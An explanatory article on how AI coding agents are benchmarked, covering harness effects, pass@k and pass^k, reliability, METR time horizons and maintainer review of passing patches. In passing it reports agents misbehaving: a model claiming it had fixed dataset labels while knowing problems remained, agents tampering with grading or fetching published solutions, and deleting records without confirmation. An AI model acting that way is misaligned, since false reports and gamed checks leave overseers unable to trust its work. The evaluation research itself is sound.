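Two benchmarks from November 2026 help show the relative size of these differences. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents on long series of requests, and *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested the judgment expected of a senior engineer. The table compares their results for successive models with some of the harness effects.

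| What changed | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, average of four models | SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | 0.2 |
| Harness: OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent, with Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | 9.2 |
| Harness: Codex or Claude Code, with GLM-5.3-Flash | Artificial Analysis index | 11 |
| Harness: Claude Code or ForgeCode, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench leaderboard | 21.8 |
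| Model: GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Artificial Analysis index | 0 |
| Model: Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 |
| Model: Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | sudo L7 | 20.0 |
| Model: Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | BOBA-Bench | 5.1 |
| Model: Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | BOBA-Bench | 22.4 |

For some pairs, a harness can therefore matter as much as a new model, partly because some model upgrades bring very little improvement. But in Liu and Han's controlled comparison, most harness differences were under 5 points.

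The effects of the model and the harness also depend on each other. In OpenCode, moving from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its replacement, V4.1-Flash, raised the number of hard tasks solved from 19 to 27 out of 45. In mini-SWE-agent, the same upgrade lowered the number from 22 to 21 in one run and 20 in another. These samples are small, but an upgrade that appears to help a lot in one harness may not help in another.

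### Standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis tests products on 322 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks include command-line work, questions about how a code base works, and code changes that a maintainer would merge. The table also includes pass rates from sudo L7, dated 13 November, and from BOBA-Bench. All the index and sudo L7 scores use the highest effort setting. The GLM-5.3 index score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. OpenCode*.

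| Agent | Index score | Cost per task on the index | sudo L7 | BOBA-Bench (all models in mini-SWE-agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 | 46.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 56 | $44.22 | 52.2% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 56 | $11.40 | 50.6% | not tested |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex | 53 | $5.12 | not listed | not tested |
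| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 53 | $7.63 | 31.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 52 | $1.51 | 33.9% | 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 52 | $11.70 | 32.2% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 40 | $5.41 | 9.4% | 51.2% |

Artificial Analysis shows no margin of error with its scores. A rough calculation from the number of tasks suggests that a gap between two leading agents is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 5 to 8 points. The range is wide because three attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at three different tasks. By this standard, chance could explain Opus 5.5's lead over the GPT-6 models but is unlikely to explain its lead over GLM-5.3.

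GLM-5.3-Flash scores 39 in Claude Code and 28 in Codex, and this 11-point harness effect also looks real. Artificial Analysis' *Devin CLI vs. OpenCode* reports a score of 36 in Devin's command-line tool, which runs the model on different servers. GPT-6 Luna scores slightly higher in Codex (26) than in Claude Code (22), but that difference could be due to chance.

Heiner and colleagues calculate the errors for sudo L7 in a similar way. The top three Claude models are clearly ahead of the 13 lowest-scoring models, and Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of Fable 5.1. The order among the top three could easily be due to chance. In October, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led SWE-Bench Pro V2, 2.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The 95% intervals (98.4 to 99.8 and 95.2 to 98.0) don't quite overlap, so the gap is small but probably real.

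GLM-5.3's ranking varies most between benchmarks. It came last of 19 models on sudo L7 but scored within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra on BOBA-Bench. Fable 5.1 and the two GPT models with sudo L7 scores trail the leaders by only a few points on the index but by at least 12 on sudo L7. A buyer could reasonably prefer GPT-6.1 Sol for routine work, since it costs about an eighth as much per task as Opus 5.5.

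These costs assume that the user pays for each token, but many people have a subscription. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also warns that a higher score doesn't make an agent best for every workflow. Comparisons across months are risky too, because the index has had eight versions since May 2026 and none of its current tests is the same as at the start.

### Three complaints about a single score

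Gorinova and colleagues argue that current benchmarks don't suit the way people now build software, and that a single score doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They want every leaderboard entry to list the exact versions of everything used and include at least one extra test in which something other than the model changes. Liu and Han would add a rerun, because without one readers could mistake luck for an effect.

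Another complaint is that many benchmarks, including SWE-bench, base their tests on one reference solution. Such tests reject some good fixes and can't assess how well an agent chooses a design. Gorinova and colleagues say developers often want agents to make that choice, and suggest tests that accept several kinds of solution, along with a clear statement of which behavior is required.

They also object that a run can take hours and show little more than whether the agent passed. A developer trying to improve the agent can't tell from this whether the instructions, the tools or the model caused a failure. For example, OpenCode scored low with Qwen3.8-27B, but the score alone didn't show that cut-off replies were a likely cause. When Liu and Han raised the length limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although chance could explain the increase.

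Tessl would benefit if customers focused more on the parts around the model, but that doesn't make the complaints wrong. Gorinova and colleagues accept that buyers need a score for the whole product, since that is what they use. They object only to using that score alone or treating it as a property of the model. A whole-product score seems right for someone choosing between two products as shipped. It is less helpful to a company that plans to use a different model, a smaller budget or its own instructions around the agent.

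### What most comparisons leave out about oversight

A score for the whole product still usually leaves out the person using it, because in most benchmarks the agent works alone from start to finish. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a collection of 6,000 real sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise resisted the agent in 44% of turns. Bhati also points out that a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when hidden tests pass, while a company starts with incomplete requirements and still has to review, deploy and maintain the result.

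A benchmark in which no one answers the agent's questions rewards guessing. If a request could mean two things, an agent that picks one has some chance of passing, while an agent that stops to ask fails. An agent that asks at the right moment could therefore be safer to work with and still score lower.

Benchmarks also rarely test how an agent responds to review. A reviewer might ask for a smaller change or point out a mistake, and some agents may handle this much better than others. In a Microsoft study that Bhati describes, 19 developers used an agent on 33 real issues. Working with the agent in small steps succeeded more often than handing over the whole issue at once. A ranking based on unattended work might not hold for teams that work in small steps.

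When an agent oversteps, its score usually doesn't drop unless a test happens to detect the damage. Artificial Analysis gives zero to agents that tamper with the grading or fetch a published solution, but those rules only protect the benchmark.

### Testing the judgment of a senior engineer

Sudo L7 is designed to measure some of what is missing. Surge AI, a data company, had experienced engineers write its 60 tasks, 38 of which are set in private code bases. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and sometimes the right response is a warning instead of code.

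Each task has a hidden list of criteria. An AI grader reads the agent's transcript, inspects and runs its code, and judges each criterion separately. An attempt passes only if it meets all the most important criteria. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent noticed a risk or reported honestly what it had checked. Heiner and colleagues give the example of a database migration that makes the correct change but deletes records without confirmation. The bad migration does essentially the same thing to the online shop's prices.

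In one task, the agent has to fix a trivial typo in a configuration file. Deploying the fix could replace the system that distributes traffic between servers, so the agent is supposed to warn the user first. In another, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one with 267 passing tests, even though the app already had this feature and the agent had seen its code. A senior engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

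Honest reporting can matter more than extra work. On a task to correct the fraud labels in a dataset, Opus 5.5 repaired more than Sonnet 5.5 but failed after reporting that it had fixed the labeling when it knew problems remained.

Every task began with something that a leading model had got wrong, so the best pass rate of 52.2% doesn't mean that agents fail at half of ordinary engineering work. The grading is also uncertain. Three AI graders agreed with an engineer on about 85% of verdicts, as often as a second engineer did. But the engineers sometimes saw the AI verdicts before giving their own, and the comparison didn't include GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the benchmark. Tasks have about six decisive criteria on average, so one wrong verdict can change the result of an attempt.

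Sudo L7 also leaves out live interaction. Nobody answers the agent's questions during an attempt, and it can ask them only in its final report. Heiner and colleagues excluded tasks that continue an earlier conversation because some harnesses can't resume a conversation.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench tests what happens when nobody checks an agent's work during a long project. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and has to build on the code left from the previous request, without being told whether that code was right.

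The ten models completed an average of 95% of requests when each started from correct code, but only 51% of whole chains. Small failure rates add up over a long project. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). That is close to the 39% of chains that the agents completed without failing a request or breaking earlier work. In the other completed chains, the agent made mistakes but fixed them by the end.

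Undetected mistakes also made later requests harder. Agents failed about twice as often when the code they started from was already broken. When their earlier code was correct, they did almost as well as they did on code written by human developers, so messy code doesn't seem to be the main problem.

After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and gave it one chance to repair the work. This small amount of oversight raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%, though some repairs broke other features. In tests with two models, a single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the message without details. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct results lowered the completion rate by at most 2 points, so an occasional false alarm does little harm when a developer tries out each feature before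 making the next request.

The messages in this experiment came from hidden tests that were always available, but a developer would miss some mistakes, and another agent would probably miss many more. When the models were asked whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. The AI reviewers in the test by Yang, He and colleagues were much better at finding bugs, but they could list five possible problems with no penalty if four were wrong.

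## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

On BOBA-Bench, agents had to complete 20 different requests in a row. An agent can also fail a task it solved earlier, even with the same instructions and code, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Running each task once can't show how often this happens, so some testers repeat each task and count the successes. The score depends heavily on how they count.

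### At least once, or every time

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, which is what a resolve rate normally estimates. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate these for one task, a tester makes n runs, counts the c successes, and works out what would happen if someone picked k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

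pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The first formula is 1 minus the share of picks that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes. The tester then averages the results over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Those runs form 45 possible pairs. Only one pair contains both failures, so at least one run succeeds in the other 44, and pass@2 is 44/45, or about 98%. Both runs succeed in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%. This shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average because a rate measured from ten runs is often a little too high or too low, and squaring enlarges the high errors more than the low ones.

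The formulas work only if n counts complete, separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark software can wrongly set n to the number of tests in a single attempt. An agent that passed 4 of 10 tests in its only attempt would then get a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passed 2 of 5 would get 100%, although both attempts failed.

That mistake would ruin a benchmark, but it may be rare. Jiang and colleagues call it current practice, but they show it only in their own benchmark's code and name no other benchmark that makes it. SWE-bench counts a whole attempt as one pass or one failure. The finding that the mistake inflates scores by 85 to 97 points comes from simulated agents, so it depends on how the researchers set up the simulation.

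The proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is also pass@k, calculated correctly. An agent that succeeds in one run out of eight gets a reliability@5 of 62.5%, though a developer who ran it once would probably see it fail.

Jiang and colleagues also ran Claude Code once on each of five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without letting it run commands. It solved one task but passed about 80% of the hidden tests on average. On one of the tasks it failed, it passed all 644 tests of existing behavior and neither of the two tests of the fix. An agent that changed nothing would have scored the same on that task, so the share of tests passed is a poor substitute for the share of tasks solved.

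### Two agents that both score 80%

Take again the two agents that both average 80%, one unpredictable on every task and the other entirely predictable:

| | 80% chance on every task | Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 32.8% | 80% |
| Tasks with both successes and failures in five runs | 67.2% | 0% |

With the first agent, extra runs are worth paying for only if the developer has a dependable test. Without one, every change needs the same careful review. Comparing two attempts helps somewhat, because exactly one will be right 32% of the time, and a difference in what they do gives the reviewer a place to look.

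Extra runs of the second agent waste money. The developer can instead learn which tasks to give to a person, but only if the failures share a recognizable feature, such as involving database migrations. Until the developer finds the pattern, a second run is likely to repeat the first one's mistake and make the wrong result look more trustworthy.

### Wrong in the same way five times

Real agents fall between these two cases, and the older ones tested so far were often closer to the second. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. Each model tried every task five times in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. Mehta recorded how often each model submitted a change and how often that change passed the hidden tests.

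| Model | Runs that submitted a change | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Ranking the models by finished runs alone would have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved slightly more tasks than GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's runs without a submission were at least easy to notice. In all five runs on one task, it searched and reread the same code until it reached the 250-step limit.

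GPT-5 solved 31 of the 50 tasks at least once, a pass@5 of 62%. If every attempt had had an independent 44% chance of success, its pass@5 would have been about 94%. Claude solved 27 tasks all five times, a pass^5 of 54%, compared with about 12% if its successes had been spread evenly across tasks. For both models, success depended much more on the task than on luck.

Mehta calls five submissions with no success a "silent semantic failure". One example comes from the astronomy library Astropy, which silently converted a certain kind of data when someone added it to a table. The correct fix removed the conversion. Claude instead took the task as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning, and all five of its attempts failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. (Claude Code's two failed tests in the pilot by Jiang and colleagues came from this task too.)

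Repeating a run can expose an error only if the runs differ. A developer comparing Claude's five attempts would have found the same decision in each, and taking a vote would have led to the warning. Adding GPT-5's attempts wouldn't have helped. Catching the error requires evidence from outside the runs, such as a test written by someone who understood the request.

Mehta also compared the text of the failed changes and found that those for the same task resembled each other far more than those for different tasks. This is weak evidence of a shared misunderstanding, and less convincing than the Astropy example, because any two attempts at one task will probably edit the same file.

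Some of the repeated failures may be due to faulty tests rather than the agents. OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent could submit five working fixes to one of them and fail every time. There were eight tasks that none of the four models ever solved, and those are most worth checking for faulty tests.

Two changes to the instructions made little difference. When Mehta asked the agents to explain the bug and their plan before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 was asked to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five failed submissions fell from 19 to 16. If an agent misreads the problem, the test it writes can contain the same mistake.

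Newer models have replaced all four and solve many more of these tasks, but they still seem to fail repeatedly on some. When Liu and Han reran newer models on hard tasks, only about 13% of outcomes changed. About half would change if an agent had an even chance of solving each task. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had, but it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions (METR, 2026).

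### Fixing a bug that is already fixed

An agent should sometimes change nothing. A user may report a bug that a colleague fixed yesterday, or mistake intended behavior for a fault. To test whether agents notice that a bug is already fixed, Mehta applied the official fix to ten of the tasks, then gave the agent the original bug report. Mehta ran each model 50 times.

The four models edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs, even though it was already correct. GPT-5 did best, correctly submitting no change in 40% of its runs, although it had submitted one every time in the main experiment. The other models rarely left the code unchanged.

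The test was somewhat unfair to the agents. They read in the bug report that something was broken and had nobody to ask about it, though agents in real use do stop to ask questions. Mehta also counted any submitted change as a failure, so an agent that only added a useful test would have failed too. With just ten tasks, a few unusual ones could have shifted the rates a lot.

Ordinary benchmarks don't reward agents for recognizing that no change is needed, because every task needs a fix and an empty submission always fails. Newer models can have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 built a donation feature that the charity app already had. An unnecessary change takes up a reviewer's time and may break something that worked. Before studying a bug fix, a reviewer should therefore check that the bug still exists in the current version.

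### Four parts of reliability

Repeated runs on identical tasks measure only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money when it repeats a task.
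- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently. The score is the success rate under the new conditions divided by the normal one, with a maximum of 1.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent knows when it has probably failed. After each task it states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that number and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
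- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. Another language model reads the record of each run and rates any violations. The score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by their average severity.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent erases a shop's price list in one task out of 100 and otherwise breaks no rules. Its safety score would be 0.99 even if the erasure were given the maximum severity of 1.

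In tests of 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely visible on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks. Safety and calibration (the match between an agent's average confidence and its actual success rate) improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency improved little. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were still sensitive to a reworded request.

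A reviewer with limited time most wants to know which changes are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has the right average confidence, but this doesn't help the reviewer find the failures. The ability to give successes higher confidence than failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The models in BOBA-Bench did little better than chance when asked whether finished code was correct.

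Part of the weak trend in consistency may come from how the researchers score it. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1, the same as one that always solves it. A better model that solves the task in three of five runs scores 0.04. GPT-5 would get a perfect consistency score on each of the 19 tasks where it submitted five wrong changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also score well because they fail more tasks in every run.

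The study has other limits. Neither benchmark tests coding, the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, and each benchmark was run with only one harness. A later version of the paper, first released in February 2026, adds models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and corrects an error in the consistency calculation, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same team. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which would show whether the pattern holds for coding agents.

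They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it has more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately. They count coding assistants among the agents whose work is checked. That fits an agent whose pull requests people read, but not one whose changes go live without human review.

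### Task length at 50% and 80% success

Developers also need to know how large a job they can hand over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them in ten minutes.

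METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, and it estimates the rest. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In its simplest form, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

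The length of task GPT-5 can complete falls sharply as the required success rate rises. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A rough extrapolation of the same curve gives under four minutes for 95% and about half a minute for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

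The curve may also be the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An agent's success rate would then hardly change between 2 and 30 minutes, so an 80% horizon of 25 minutes is much less precise than it sounds. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes would also take far less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

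An agent with a 50% horizon can behave like either of the two agents in the 80% example, or somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks was therefore about 33%, and its pass@6 about 67%.

Horizons have grown very quickly since GPT-5. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success. According to the same report, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed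 very similar trends. If the ratio between them is still the same as for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours.

The exact lengths are uncertain. In January, the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, though the November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The rapid growth is therefore much better established than any single horizon estimate.

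METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and automatic grading. The people whose times set the task lengths didn't know the projects, and a maintainer who knows the code would finish many of the tasks sooner. A job that takes the maintainer a week would therefore take a newcomer longer, and may be well beyond a one-week horizon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

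For unattended work, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon, though even 80% may be too low a standard. A developer who leaves an agent ten separate tasks overnight at its 80% horizon should expect two failures. If the tasks are independent, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time. At the 50% horizon, the developer should expect five failures, and the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. In either case, somebody has to find out which changes are wrong. The agent might finish all ten tasks in an hour, but checking them could take much longer.

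The difference is clearest on very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take a human over eight hours. According to the forum version, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time but only four reliably. A developer with a good way to check the results could have tried it on most of these tasks, but could safely have left it unsupervised on only four.

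## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

Maintainers want a change to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave other features working, so they may refuse one that passes every hidden test in a benchmark. METR (2026) found that the share of tasks with a patch maintainers would merge was, on average, about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

### How METR set up the review

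METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, in a private copy of the old code. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. For each one, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

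METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It spread different attempts at the same task over separate rounds, and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient over time. It also deleted debugging files that agents had left behind and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, both of which favored the agents.

### Adjusting for human patches

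Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. But they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the objections were probably minor.

METR then divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by this 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning that they accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The benchmark scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

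METR reports the gap both ways, and the other figures in this table follow from the two gaps by arithmetic:

| Average of the five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | about 58% | about 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap in points | 34.9 (standard error 2.2) | 24.2 (standard error 2.7) |

By these figures, maintainers would reject about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted share as "roughly half".

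The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap, because METR treated the 68% baseline acceptance rate as exact. With 47 patches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some fixes that were already in their projects. If so, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

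METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found that valid work had failed the tests on one task. Those patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI found unfair tests in many more of the benchmark's tasks. Even so, unfair tests probably don't explain the gap, because to close it, maintainers would have to accept about 39% of the patches that failed the tests, as often as they accepted the ones that passed.

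### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. The most serious was a failure of core functionality, meaning the patch didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own. In the shop's price bug, for example, an agent might correct the product page but leave the checkout rounding 19.99 down to 19.

A patch could also fix the problem but break other code. For example, the shop's new decimal prices might crash an accounting export that accepts only whole numbers. SWE-bench Verified can miss this because it runs only some of a project's tests.

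The third reason was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later benchmark. The agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it only for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each long warning.

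The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just poor quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

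### Whether acceptance rose more slowly than scores

METR also compared the models by release date. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. This evidence is weak and depends on which models are included. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

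The results by project show how much firmer the gap is than the trend:

| Project | Adjusted gap in points | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (it rose faster) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 |

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that the acceptance rate did not improve after early 2025. Its author tested three patterns by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and METR's rising line (0.0129).

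That is a fair reason to doubt METR's rising line, but it is weak evidence that progress had stopped. With only five models, a flat line can easily do better than a more complicated fit because there is too little data to support one. It even did better than the step that the author saw in the chart. Three of the five models were from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet series, so they don't show how its most capable models were improving. The author acknowledges having no comparable data on newer models.

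METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. For GPT-5, the two figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are short. They also appear to be based on the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, which makes the difference look larger.

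According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, argues that even a tenfold shortfall won't last long because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, models' horizon under maintainer review would grow from 8 to 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months. But their horizon on the tests would presumably grow too, and if both grew at the same rate, each new model's benchmark score would be just as misleading.

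### Why the gap is not a fixed limit

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write code maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. The study used only one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

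The reviews were somewhat artificial because the maintainers couldn't use the automated checks that normally run on a pull request and were judging fixes for old bugs. A maintainer who requests changes may also want only a small correction. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found that in live projects, 15.4% of agents' merged pull requests had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent.

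METR's result is therefore mainly a warning about how people read benchmark scores. An agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's open issues without help, but it may still be very useful to a developer who reviews its patches and sends them back for changes.

### Grading whether a change could be merged

FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tries to build the maintainers' standards into the grading. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria for grading each task, which can cover six areas:

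| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to a valid but different design |
| Existing features still work | Commands that must run without an error |
| The code builds and meets formatting rules | The project's own build and style checks |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | They must fail on the old, unfixed code |
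| The change stays within its scope | Limits on which files it touches and how large it is |
| The code is well designed and readable | A language model compares it with written criteria |

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them, and such a change scores zero. Any other change gets a score based on all the criteria, including minor ones. The share of changes that meet every blocker is therefore at least as high as the average score, and may be much higher.

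The check on the agent's own tests addresses a weakness in ordinary review. *Merged, Not Measured* found that the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code. It also found that 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or made performance worse. A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change works, so a benchmark of mergeability still needs to test what the code does.

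To look for weak criteria, the developers tried to get a good score with a wrong or incomplete solution. They also wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the grader would reject it. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Epoch AI notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

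Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode has maintainers set the standards in advance, and no maintainer reads each finished patch. The grader can therefore miss an objection that maintainers forgot to write down. If a maintainer's blocker is too particular, the grader may also reject a change that the same maintainer would have accepted.

### Results for 2026 models

Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the equivalent set in version 1.1, although scores from the two versions are not exactly comparable.

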